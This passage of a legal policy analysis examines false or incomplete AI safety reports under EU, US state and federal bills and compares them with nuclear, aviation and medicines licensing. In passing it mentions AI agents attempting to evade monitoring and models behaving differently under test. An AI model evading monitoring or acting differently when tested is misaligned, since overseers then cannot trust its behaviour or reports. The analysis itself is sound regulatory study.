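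The EU's nearest equivalent to a safety case is the Model Report. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promise to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. In some cases they can submit it up to 15 business days later if they send an interim version first. The report explains why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would undermine the reasoning. Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe its justification has been materially undermined. For their most capable models, they normally update it at least every six months.

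Of the regimes covered here, the code comes closest to imposing a duty to correct safety cases. It also has a sensible schedule for reporting incidents: a quick initial report, further reports at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a developer for a false Model Report, because the developer sends it under the code and not in response to a request under Article 91. Article 101 allows fines for a developer that failed to comply with such a request "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The quoted words could cover anything the developer supplies, but the more natural reading seems to be that they cover only answers to requests, since Article 91 mentions the fines only in connection with requests. The Commission can easily avoid the problem by formally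 requesting the Model Report it already has. The developer must then either stand by the document or correct it.

### China and South Korea

In China, the main penalty for a dishonest algorithm filing is cancellation. Companies that offer recommendation algorithms able to influence public opinion must file details with the authorities, and since 2023 so must providers of generative AI services with the same ability. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the authorities can cancel a filing that a company obtained by concealing facts or supplying false materials. In serious cases they can also fine the company, but only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

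South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest systems to report to the science ministry on how they manage risk. As enacted, it sets fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for violations such as failing to appoint a local representative or ignoring a corrective order. It has no separate fine for a false report.

### The FRONTIER Act's public report

Section 4(e) of the FRONTIER Act applies to the transparency report that a developer publishes with a new or substantially modified model. The developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" any subject the report must cover. The phrase "false impression" is useful because it covers the nine-test report whether or not any particular sentence in it is false. The section has no materiality test, so a developer that knowingly overstated the number of languages its model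 supports would technically be in breach.

The bill's weak point is that it covers only knowingly inaccurate statements, so a compliance manager who never checks whether a statement is accurate isn't liable. The bill also has the same exception as SB 53, for statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. In California, the exception softens a rule that would otherwise be strict. It is odd in this bill because few statements are both knowingly inaccurate and made in good faith, though a deliberately rounded number might be.

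A court could give the exception more effect by applying "knowingly" only to inaccurate statements. A developer would then be liable for carelessly conveying a false impression unless it had acted reasonably. The grammar barely permits this reading. Most readers would apply "knowingly" to both halves of the sentence, and a developer facing a penalty would argue for that interpretation.

The list of required contents may do more for completeness than section 4(e). The report must include information relating to "each assessment" of catastrophic risk that the developer conducts under its framework, and the results of each. Leaving out an entire assessment would breach this requirement whatever the developer knew, and section 4(j) penalises any violation of section 4. On its face, this goes further than SB 53, which requires only summaries. But the bill's next paragraph refers to "the summaries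 described in this subsection", although the subsection has not described any, and a developer could cite that line to justify disclosing less.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A misleading report that stayed on a company's website for 30 days might lead to a penalty of up to $30 million. The developer would argue that it made the statement only once, on the day of publication. If the government won this point, developers would have a strong reason to correct reports quickly, and the lack of an explicit correction duty would matter less.

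### What governs the confidential reports?

The truthfulness rule in Section 4(e) covers only the transparency report, not the developer's safety framework, quarterly summaries or incident reports. A developer that deploys a model in secret for security reasons may send its transparency report to the Commerce Department and publish it later. This is the only case in which the rule applies to a confidential document.

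If a developer tells the department in its quarterly summary that its internal AI agents have never tried to evade monitoring, but its own risk assessment records six attempts, the government could invoke section 4(j). The bill requires a summary of the assessment, and a document that contradicts the assessment is arguably not a summary of it. This argument is plausible, but the bill has a truthfulness rule for one report and not for the others in the same section. Courts usually presume that such a difference is deliberate, as the Supreme Court explained in *Russello v. United States* (1983). The argument also fails if the assessment itself was wrong because the security team never passed on its logs, since the summary would still accurately reflect the assessment.

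The government would have a stronger case under section 1001, the false-statements offence, because these reports go to a federal department. The bill would also help prosecutors with deliberate omissions, because its list of what an incident report must contain would create a legal duty to disclose, which was missing in *Safavian*. The offence would still not cover careless errors or omissions.

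Regulations could narrow the gap. The bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, prescribe formats and procedures for submissions and require more information in incident reports. A form that required developers to list every relevant test would help a lot. However, the Under Secretary would not have to use the power over formats and procedures, and that power is a weak basis for penalising careless errors.

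As introduced, the bill makes deliberate lies in confidential reports a crime through existing law, but it probably does nothing about careless false statements. This seems backwards, because outsiders can check only the public report.

The confidential reports would also cover more kinds of incidents than California's do. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model, and any theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), even if no one is hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report once it has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

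The drafters may have left incident reports out of section 4(e) to encourage frank early reporting. That would justify a generous good-faith exception, which the bill already has, but not the absence of any rule. It also doesn't explain why the section omits quarterly summaries, which a developer has three months to prepare. A one-line amendment extending section 4(e) from "a report under subsection (d)" to any submission under section 4 would fix the omission, though the knowledge standard would remain.

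### Stricter rules for less important documents

The registration statement under the FRONTIER Act contains little that bears on safety. A large developer lists its names and addresses, main owners and contact people. If it submits false information, it owes $10,000 for each day of non-compliance, even if the error was immaterial or the developer made it unknowingly and in good faith. The developer must also renew the statement by the date of any material change, which is one of the clearest correction duties in the Act.

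Strict liability is reasonable for facts that a company can easily look up. But it is odd that a developer would be liable for carelessly misstating its office address and not for carelessly misstating how it lost control of a model.

The rule for post-assessment reports is better. A very large developer, meaning one with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, faces penalties of up to $1 million a day for "a material misrepresentation or omission". This is the bill's only truthfulness rule for developers that expressly covers omissions. It also has no express knowledge requirement, whereas the same section forbids an IVO to "knowingly" make a material misrepresentation or omission, so a court would probably conclude that a developer can be liable even if it didn't know its report was false or incomplete.

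Unfortunately, the post-assessment report is the document that needs such a rule least. It consists mainly of a copy of the developer's framework, the IVO's contact details, and a summary of the IVO's findings and opinion. The IVO will already have sent its full assessment to the Commerce Department, so an official can compare the two and see what the report leaves out.

Facts that only the developer knows are more likely to appear in two other documents. Within 14 days of an assessment, the developer must describe to the IVO the fixes it has made or plans to make. If the IVO later files a supplemental report, the developer must also tell the department how it is responding. The rule on misrepresentations and omissions does not mention either document.

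The bill also requires an IVO to notify the department within seven days of determining that a developer's claim in an earlier post-assessment report is no longer accurate or is materially misleading. The developer has no matching duty, although it will often find out first. The IVO's lead assessor must also certify that the IVO's own report is accurate and omits nothing material, but nobody at the developer has to sign a similar statement.

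### What would happen to state law

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers. SB 53's ban on misleading statements does target them, so Section 9 would probably block it. The federal rule that would replace the ban covers only knowingly misleading statements in a single document, whereas SB 53 covers careless ones in any document.

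The word "new" could mean only obligations that states create after the federal act, in which case SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive. But the bill stops states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it is meant to cover existing laws too. The stakes have also grown since the spring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois has passed its own frontier safety bill, SB 315. It also notes that an earlier discussion draft from the same two lead sponsors would have restricted state laws for three years, whereas Section 9 has no end date.

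One of those sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released an outline of a revised bill on 19 November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it converts section 9 into "floor preemption", under which state laws survive if they are more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also broaden the rules on reporting incidents. Developers would face new audits and have to disclose more about recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to develop their own successors with little human involvement.

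Neither account mentions any change to section 4(e). If the new bill expands incident reporting without changing that section, developers will give the government even more information that no truthfulness rule covers.

With a federal floor, courts would also have to decide what counts as more protective. SB 53's clause covers more statements than section 4(e) and doesn't require proof of knowledge, but its penalty doesn't increase daily and applies only to large developers. A court might keep California's prohibition alongside the federal penalty if it compared the two laws clause by clause, but it could go either way if it compared them as a whole. The revised bill would be much easier to apply if it specified which comparison to make.

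### Where the bills stand

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. In a November announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan promised the full text of the new version, but according to Broadband Breakfast it had not appeared by 29 November. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the start of December, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

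The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. The FRONTIER Act is very unlikely to pass before then. If it lapses, Trahan would have to reintroduce her version in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

A second House bill, the American AI Security Act, would require submissions before a model's release. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain models, with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November. It will lapse on the same date as the first bill unless it passes.

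The agency would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer could generally release it only after adopting the agency's recommendations. But if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This makes completeness much more important, because a developer could leave out its worst test results and let the review period run out while officials asked for them. The simplest safeguard would be to start the 30 days only when the agency has a complete submission.

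## How nuclear, aviation and medicines licensing treat false or incomplete applications

The American AI Security Act would move AI a step closer to licensing, in which a company must submit evidence and get approval before it may sell or operate a product. US regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines have worked this way for decades, and companies have misled all three. The nuclear rule is the most useful model for AI because it covers omissions and honest mistakes, and because nuclear regulators have already debated at length how harshly to treat such mistakes.

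### The nuclear rule and its weaker companion

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants in the United States. The first paragraph of its rule *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the information that applicants and licensees give the Commission to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". It applies the same standard to records that they must keep by law.

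That sentence has no fault standard and no good-faith exception. Under such a rule, the AI developer whose tenth test result was missing would be in breach regardless of why it was missing. If the law also required the developer to keep a test log, an error in the log would be a breach even if no official ever asked to see it.

The nuclear industry objected to applying the standard to records. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987), a memorandum from the Commission's secretary with the draft rule attached, includes a prediction of a "compliance nightmare" if the standard covered every internal quality file. The Commission replied that an incomplete quality file was already a violation and that it wasn't asking anyone to keep new records.

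Under the second paragraph of section 50.9, a company that identifies information with a "significant implication" for public safety or national security must notify the NRC within two working days, even if the NRC hasn't asked for it.

This notification duty is much narrower than the duty in the first paragraph. Many facts could influence an NRC decision without having a significant implication for public safety. More importantly, a company breaches the notification duty only if it has recognised the significance of what it knows. If an engineer sees rust on a pipe and wrongly records it as routine, its significance has not been identified, so the two-day notification period does not start.

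The Commission chose this limit deliberately. According to Chilk's memorandum, several commenters complained that "significant" was vague and that cautious licensees would send the agency too much information. The Commission answered that a company would not have to guess what the NRC might consider material, and would have to report only what it already recognised as important. Officials could also look for objective signs that the company had recognised the information's importance, the Commission said. An emergency meeting of senior engineers would presumably be one such sign.

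The notification duty still gives a company a reason not to investigate too closely. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry which found that governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. The NRC can tolerate this weakness because the duty applies only to information that no other rule requires a company to report, and other NRC rules cover equipment defects, emergencies and a long list of plant events. AI laws have few such rules, so a lawmaker who copied only the notification duty would have few other reporting requirements to make up for its weakness.

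### North Anna: false statements without lies

Section 50.9 grew out of a dispute about geology. Between 1968 and 1973, the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) was seeking licences to build four reactors at North Anna, Virginia. A licensing board within the NRC later found that the company had made 12 material false statements while doing so and fined it $60,000. Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975) describes the penalties, which also included orders to company officials, as the most severe in the board's 13-year history. After appeals within the agency, the Commission found seven false statements in 1976 and set the fine at $32,500.

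The statements concerned a geological fault at the site. The Commission also considered VEPCO's omissions. The company had twice failed to present evidence of suspected faulting at its construction permit hearings and had not handed over reports by its own geology consultant.

VEPCO had several points in its favor. All parties agreed that it had believed its statements when it made them. In a separate case, the agency had found the site stable and safe for a nuclear plant. The Atomic Energy Act also referred only to a "material false statement" and did not mention omissions.

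The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held Virginia Electric and Power Company liable for false statements, and a federal appeals court upheld its reasoning in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (4th Cir. 1978). A company could be liable without knowing that its statement was false. Silence about an issue of major importance to a licensing decision could also count as a false statement. Information was material if a reasonable member of the NRC's staff should consider it in doing their job.

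Under this test, information can be material even if it turns out to be harmless. The fault at North Anna did not make the site unsafe, but the NRC's staff had to know about it to reach that conclusion. Similarly, an ambiguous test result may well mean nothing, but the AI developer that finds it shouldn't be the only one to decide that.

The court also considered opinions, which will come up often in safety cases. The Commission had cleared VEPCO of two charges concerning a consultant's opinion, and the court agreed because the consultant had sincerely held the opinion and had based it on investigations that were neither inadequate nor negligent. But the court saw no sign that the Commission would excuse an insincere opinion or a false statement disguised as an opinion. This seems a sensible rule for AI too, although it is harder to say what counts as an adequate investigation of a language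 model than of a rock formation.

An environmental group complained that the $32,500 penalty was absurdly mild. The court found it reasonable because VEPCO had not intended to deceive. Lack of intent probably also explains why the Justice Department recommended against prosecuting the company under section 1001, the criminal false-statements offence. The civil rule therefore covered conduct that would have been hard to prosecute as a crime.

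### Separating mistakes from lies

After the North Anna case, the NRC applied the label "material false statement" to both honest mistakes and deliberate lies. Most people hear that phrase as an accusation of lying. The Commission came to worry that companies would withhold information to avoid the label, much as lawyers might now advise AI developers to say less. A few commenters wanted to keep the label because they thought the stigma made companies more careful.

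The Commission disagreed, and in December 1987 it adopted section 50.9, which used the neutral phrase "complete and accurate". It reserved the old label for egregious cases. According to Chilk's memorandum, these would mainly be written or sworn statements that someone made knowing they were wrong, or with "careless disregard" for whether they were right. The Commission described careless disregard as recklessness or callous indifference towards one's responsibilities, which is worse than ordinary carelessness.

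Honest mistakes were still violations, but the NRC would take the company's state of mind into account when it decided how serious the violation was. The 1987 policy graded violations by severity level, with Level I the worst. A violation could reach a given level through the company's fault or through the importance of the information:

| Severity level in 1987 | Fault that was enough | Importance that was enough |
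|---|---|---|
| I or II | Wilful failure, or careless disregard by a company official | The truth would probably have led to regulatory action, such as an order to justify keeping the licence |
| III | Inadequate action by officials, short of careless disregard | The truth would probably have made the NRC reconsider its position or make substantial further inquiries |
| IV | None needed | More than minor significance |

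The NRC still grades inaccurate information from Level I to Level IV. It now grades most other reactor problems by colour, from green to red, according to how much they raise the risk of an accident. That method doesn't suit false reports, which may prevent the NRC from doing its job without making the reactor any less safe.

Suppose a software fault dropped the AI developer's tenth test. Nobody was careless, so the fault column does not apply. But if the regulator would have intervened on seeing the result, the importance of the information makes this a Level I or II violation. Under SB 53, the same developer would have a complete defence.

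The nuclear approach seems better to methodical regulators and harsher to companies that make honest errors, but it works only because the NRC can cite a company for a violation without fining it. Under SB 53, California's attorney general has to bring a civil action, which is disproportionate for an omission as small as a missing row in a table. A state that wants strict liability for honest errors should first give someone the power to issue a mild sanction easily.

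The NRC was also lenient towards companies that corrected their own errors. It would generally take no action if a company promptly found and fixed an error before the agency relied on the information or questioned it. Otherwise, it would consider how easy the error was to detect, how quickly the company corrected it, and who noticed it first. This gives companies a reason to keep checking a document after they submit it and to correct errors quickly, because the leniency may end once an official questions the information.

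The NRC treated oral statements separately because people speaking from memory have no time to check with colleagues. It would not normally act on a mistaken oral statement unless the speaker was at least seriously careless or a company official got significant information wrong. It could also act if it had sent the company a transcript or meeting summary containing the error and the company failed to correct it in time. AI regulators will hold many video calls with developers' engineers, and they could easily copy the practice of sending a summary afterwards.

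### Davis-Besse

The best-known breach of section 50.9 happened at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant run by a subsidiary of the energy company FirstEnergy. In 2001 operators of other reactors found cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. That August the NRC asked plants with similar designs how they had inspected their nozzles. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to carry out a new inspection by the end of the year, but FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the following spring.

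In a series of letters that autumn, the company assured the NRC that its earlier inspections supported continued operation. The letters misrepresented how good those inspections had been. Boric acid from leaked reactor coolant had dried into a crust on the vessel's lid, which stopped inspectors from seeing many of the nozzles. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant, but they accepted a compromise that let it run until mid-February 2002.

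In March 2002, workers repairing the nozzles found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. A stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick had been holding in the coolant.

In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever, for violations that included providing inaccurate information and operating a leaking reactor. The next year the company agreed to pay $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. It accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. The plant was shut for two years, and repairs and replacement power cost about $600 million, far more than the penalties.

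Prosecutors also charged two FirstEnergy employees, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, and a contractor. Juries acquitted the contractor and convicted both employees under section 1001, but neither employee went to prison.

Geisen's case shows how much can depend on the fault standard. The NRC had barred him from the nuclear industry for five years, but in 2009 its licensing board lifted the ban by two votes to one, because the staff had not proved that he knew the letters were wrong. The NRC's misconduct rule for individuals required actual knowledge. The judge in the criminal trial had allowed the jury to convict if Geisen had deliberately avoided learning the truth, so the jury could have convicted him on a basis that the NRC's rule did not cover. The company could not have used his ignorance as a defence under section 50.9.

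### Does the current rewrite touch section 50.9?

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The agency's broad proposal for reactors, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, followed on 1 July 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* counts 17 measures in the 553-page proposal.

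None of the major changes listed in the proposal's summary concerns section 50.9, though a document of that length could still contain a minor edit to it. A second proposal, for microreactors, would also amend the part of the regulations that contains the section, according to a list from HPS (2026), the professional society for radiation safety. But the NRC appears to want to keep the duty. A parallel rule for newer types of licence, eCFR's *§ 52.6 Completeness and accuracy of information*, was in force in August 2026 with nearly identical wording. The microreactor proposal, which the NRC's *Proposed Part 57* presents as a route to rapid licensing, includes a section with the same title, according to its table of contents in the Federal Register (2026).

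The duty may still come to cover less. The July proposal would let plant operators make more changes without asking the NRC first, and would relax some of the detail required in applications for construction permits. A company can't wrongly omit information that it no longer has to submit. More of the important information would then be in company records, which the NRC sees only if an inspector asks for them. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Power Magazine that he was aiming for the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

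### Aviation and the 737 MAX

When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, its falsification rule, section 21.2 of Title 14, prohibited any "fraudulent, intentionally false, or misleading statement" in an application or in records used to show compliance. The FAA could refuse, suspend or revoke a certificate over a breach. The word "misleading" covered half-truths, but the rule did not require applicants to tell the FAA everything important.

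The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds, including those in the minutes after take-off. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, learned of the extension during a simulator session in November 2016. He wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators.

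Forkner had been dealing with the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need, but he did not tell it about the change. The group's final report omitted MCAS, as did airlines' manuals and training. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a faulty sensor triggered the software. The crashes killed 346 people.

According to Boeing's later agreement with the Justice Department, other Boeing employees had described the wider version of MCAS to the FAA officials who were assessing whether the aircraft was airworthy. A duty to inform "the regulator" would therefore have let Boeing argue that it had complied. AI developers will also deal with several offices. In California, they send summaries of internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services, while the attorney general enforces the law. A form that names the official who needs each piece of information would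 prevent some of these arguments, as would a requirement to correct a statement with the people who originally received it.

The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, and in January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to defer prosecution. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest went to airlines. A jury acquitted Forkner in 2022. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaching the agreement. After a judge rejected a proposed guilty plea, Boeing and the prosecutors reached a new deal, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025 with no one convicted of misleading the FAA.

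Congress had changed the law much faster, through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act requires applicants for large passenger aircraft to give the FAA "safety critical information". For any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, this includes how the system works, what it is meant to do and how it can fail. Applicants must also disclose new information or design changes that would materially alter an earlier submission. That duty would clearly cover Forkner's silence after the simulator session.

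A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot's certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a manufacturer's behalf. This would be a serious punishment for a test pilot, but it has no equivalent for AI engineers, who don't need a licence to work.

Congress clearly wrote the list with MCAS in mind. The next failure may involve something that isn't on the list, but specific items are much harder to evade than a general duty to be complete. Boeing could hardly dispute that MCAS moved the aircraft's nose, whereas it could argue about whether a training group needed to know about a software change. A similar rule for AI might require developers to disclose any test in which a model evaded its monitoring, and add a general completeness duty to cover whatever the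 drafters didn't foresee.

### Medicines and the power to stop reading

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may refuse to approve a new drug, or withdraw an existing approval, if the application contains an "untrue statement of a material fact". The statute doesn't require proof of intent. The FDA's Application Integrity Policy also allows it to stop reviewing a company's applications when it can no longer trust the company's data.

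The FDA adopted the policy in 1991 in response to a scandal in the generic drugs industry. Some manufacturers had bribed FDA officials, and some had submitted false data. In a few cases they had tested a brand-name drug and presented the results as those of their own product.

When the FDA finds evidence of wrongdoing that raises significant doubts about a company's data, it investigates how far the problem extends and suspends scientific review of the affected applications in the meantime. Before the FDA resumes its review, the company must cooperate with the investigation, identify everyone involved in the wrongdoing and remove them from positions where they could affect the data. It must also commission a credible internal review, normally with outside consultants, and commit to a plan for preventing a recurrence. The FDA may then inspect the company to check that it has met these conditions.

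The policy shifts the burden of proof from the FDA to the company, which has to show that its remaining data are reliable. The FDA can limit the policy to a single site, as it did in 2009 when it stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from one factory of the Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy. A suspended review may hurt a drug company more than a fine, because each month of delay means lost sales.

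This leverage largely disappears once the FDA has approved a product. In May 2019 it approved Zolgensma, a gene therapy for infants with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that often kills in early childhood. Five weeks later the manufacturer, a Novartis subsidiary named AveXis, told the FDA that someone had manipulated data in the application, which came from mouse tests comparing batches of the therapy.

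AveXis had received allegations of manipulation in March, more than two months before the approval. Novartis said the company had wanted to investigate before reporting anything. The FDA said publicly that it would have wanted to know and might have delayed its decision, but the human trials were unaffected and it still considered the therapy safe and effective. It left Zolgensma on the market and closed the matter in 2020 without a penalty.

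Withdrawing the therapy would have deprived sick infants of treatment because someone had altered mouse data. An AI regulator might face a milder version of this problem if it found a false statement in the safety report of a model that hospitals and businesses already relied on. It would need sanctions that penalize the developer without taking the model away from its users.

The Zolgensma case also shows a weakness in correction duties that begin when a company "identifies" a problem. A company that has received an allegation can say it won't know whether there is a problem until it has finished investigating. Had the NRC's notification duty applied, AveXis could plausibly have argued that the two working days did not start until the summer. Novartis later offered a better trigger when it promised to tell the FDA within five business days of receiving any credible allegation about the integrity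 of data in a pending application. The regulator would get some false alarms, but it would learn of real problems while it could still delay its decision.

### Licences, test methods and inspectors

*Catastrophic Liability* argues that AI regulation can learn a great deal from nuclear power and aviation. Kierans and colleagues accept that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear than those of a nuclear accident, but they think progress in classifying AI risks is narrowing the difference. They mainly discuss documentation and liability. How well the comparison extends to a duty of accuracy depends on what the regulator can do with the information, and AI regulators lack several things that made the older rules work.

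The most obvious difference from nuclear, aviation and medicines licensing is that California, New York and the EU don't require a developer to get permission before it releases a general-purpose model. The EU comes closest, since the Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market. The 30-day review in the American AI Security Act would be closer to licensing if Congress passed it.

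Without a licence, the regulator lacks both a threat and a clear decision against which to judge materiality. Information is material only if it could influence a decision, and at North Anna everyone knew that the decision was whether to allow construction. A Californian official who receives a quarterly risk summary isn't deciding anything in particular, so a developer could argue that nothing in it is material. The NRC's 1987 policy suggests an answer, because it took account of information that would have prompted substantial further inquiries. On that approach, whether to demand the logs after seeing the tenth test is a decision, even if no licence depends on it.

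AI regulation also has very few settled test methods. Drug companies often agree with the FDA in advance on what a trial will measure. Kierans and colleagues point to DO-178C, an aircraft software standard that requires companies to document their work throughout development so that auditors can trace it. At Davis-Besse, the NRC could ask whether anyone had inspected each nozzle because the number of nozzles was known. Nobody has a comparable list of what to check in a frontier model, and developers can reasonably disagree about whether a new prompt counts as a new test.

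This makes completeness harder to define for AI, but it affects accuracy much less, because a developer that invents its own test can still report truthfully how it ran the test and how often the model passed. The NRC's notification duty poses a greater difficulty, because it assumes that engineers will recognise a serious danger when they see one. Any nuclear engineer would recognise that a hole in a reactor vessel is serious, but AI researchers still disagree about how worried to be when a model behaves differently under test. A company could therefore sincerely fail to "identify" the information that the regulator most wanted.

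The NRC also stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, while no AI law in force places officials inside a developer's offices. The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations would be the closest equivalent, but the developer would hire them.

Davis-Besse had resident inspectors throughout. In a 2004 review, Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, found that the NRC had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer. Inspectors had seen signs of leaking boric acid but had not realised how serious they were. The FAA, by contrast, had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing's own employees.

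A repair crew found the hole at Davis-Besse, two crashes drew attention to MCAS, and AveXis reported its own manipulated data. Officials reading the submissions made none of these decisive discoveries. An AI regulator with no inspectors on site and no standard list of tests should expect to catch even fewer false reports by reading them, so it has even more reason to copy the parts of these regimes that get companies to come forward, such as the NRC's leniency for prompt corrections and Novartis's promise to report data problems within five days.

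## Setting the standard for safety cases and capability reports

The nuclear rule's phrase "complete and accurate" is a good starting point for an AI law, but the drafter would still have to define both terms. A developer can accurately report how often a model broke into a practice network. It is less obvious what accuracy means for the claim that the model is safe enough to release, or when a report on a system nobody fully understands is complete.

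### Results, methods, inferences and forecasts

Most statements in a safety submission are of four kinds, and a duty that suits one kind may be unfair or useless for another.

| Kind of statement | Example | What the law can require |
|---|---|---|
| Result | "The model broke into the practice network in four of 50 attempts." | Truth |
| Method | "We switched off the safeguards and allowed eight hours for each attempt." | Truth, with enough detail to show the choices that affected the result |
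| Inference | "The model cannot give a novice enough help to carry out a serious cyberattack." | An honest opinion with a reasonable basis, and no misleading omissions |
| Forecast | "Better prompting will not change this within a year." | The same as for an inference, plus the assumptions behind it |

Results are the easiest claims to verify, since a report of four break-ins can be checked against the log. Descriptions of method are also factual, but they can contain judgments that look like measurements. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refused a task in a capability test, nobody could tell whether it would have succeeded, and OpenAI counted these refusals as successes.

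This was the cautious choice. Martino Lena calls it defensible and accepts that OpenAI partly disclosed it, but the card did not distinguish it from a technical step. A developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score from the same logs without making an arithmetic error.

She proposes that the EU's AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life at which developers must make such choices. Developers would have to explain their choice at each point, but the Office would not tell them what to choose. The explanations could be long, because by her own account dozens of these choices go into a model's safety profile. A narrower rule would cover the choices that matter most by requiring developers to give a test's result both ways if another reasonable way of scoring it would change the conclusion.

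### When an honest opinion is misleading

Inferences and forecasts need a different standard from results, because a developer can conclude honestly and carefully that a model is safe and still be wrong. If every such mistake broke the law, lawyers would discourage developers from stating any conclusions.

The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing home residents, told investors it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare over payments from those manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought Omnicare's shares then sued under section 11 of the Securities Act, which doesn't require proof of intent to deceive. The funds did not dispute that Omnicare's opinion was sincere.

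As in the North Anna case, a sincere opinion did not become a false statement just because it proved wrong, but an insincere one could break the law. The Court added that a company can be liable for a false fact inside an opinion, and gave the example of a chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the sharpest picture because they use a patented technology. If there is no such technology, she can be liable even though she said "I believe."

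A company can also be liable for leaving out facts about how it reached its opinion. The statement "We believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead investors if the company never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers advised the opposite. A reasonable investor expects the opinion to fit the information the company has.

The same reasoning would apply well to the AI developer that left its tenth cyberattack test out of its report. Suppose it writes, "We believe the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, because it stayed below the danger threshold on every test." The stated reason is false, whatever the developer believes. Without that reason, the sentence would still be misleading, because an official would assume that the belief fits the developer's own results.

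A more specific opinion implies that more work went into it. The Court compared a belief that a company has 1.3 million televisions in its warehouse with a belief that it has enough to meet demand, and said a reasonable person would expect a more detailed investigation behind the exact number. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues has a very specific objective, a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million. A developer that claims to have met this objective implies that it can estimate such small probabilities, but it probably has no way to do so.

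Justice Scalia thought the majority was reading too many implied facts into statements of opinion. The majority answered that a company's opinions about its own business carry more weight because it has special knowledge of that business. It cited an English judgment of 1884, which held that when one side knows the facts better, its statement of opinion implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion. An AI developer is in a similar position, since it usually knows more about its systems than its regulator does.

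But *Omnicare* interprets only one section of one statute. The Court stressed that section 11 does not require companies to disclose the basis of every opinion, so an investor who sues must identify the particular fact that the company left out. The pension funds could cite a warning from one of Omnicare's own lawyers, but an official who has never seen an AI developer's test logs has no such fact to cite.

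The Court also doubted that liability would make companies say less, because they have to talk about their products to sell them. A developer has no such motive to disclose information in a confidential report to a safety regulator. An AI law should therefore require the developer to state its opinion and explain the basis for it.

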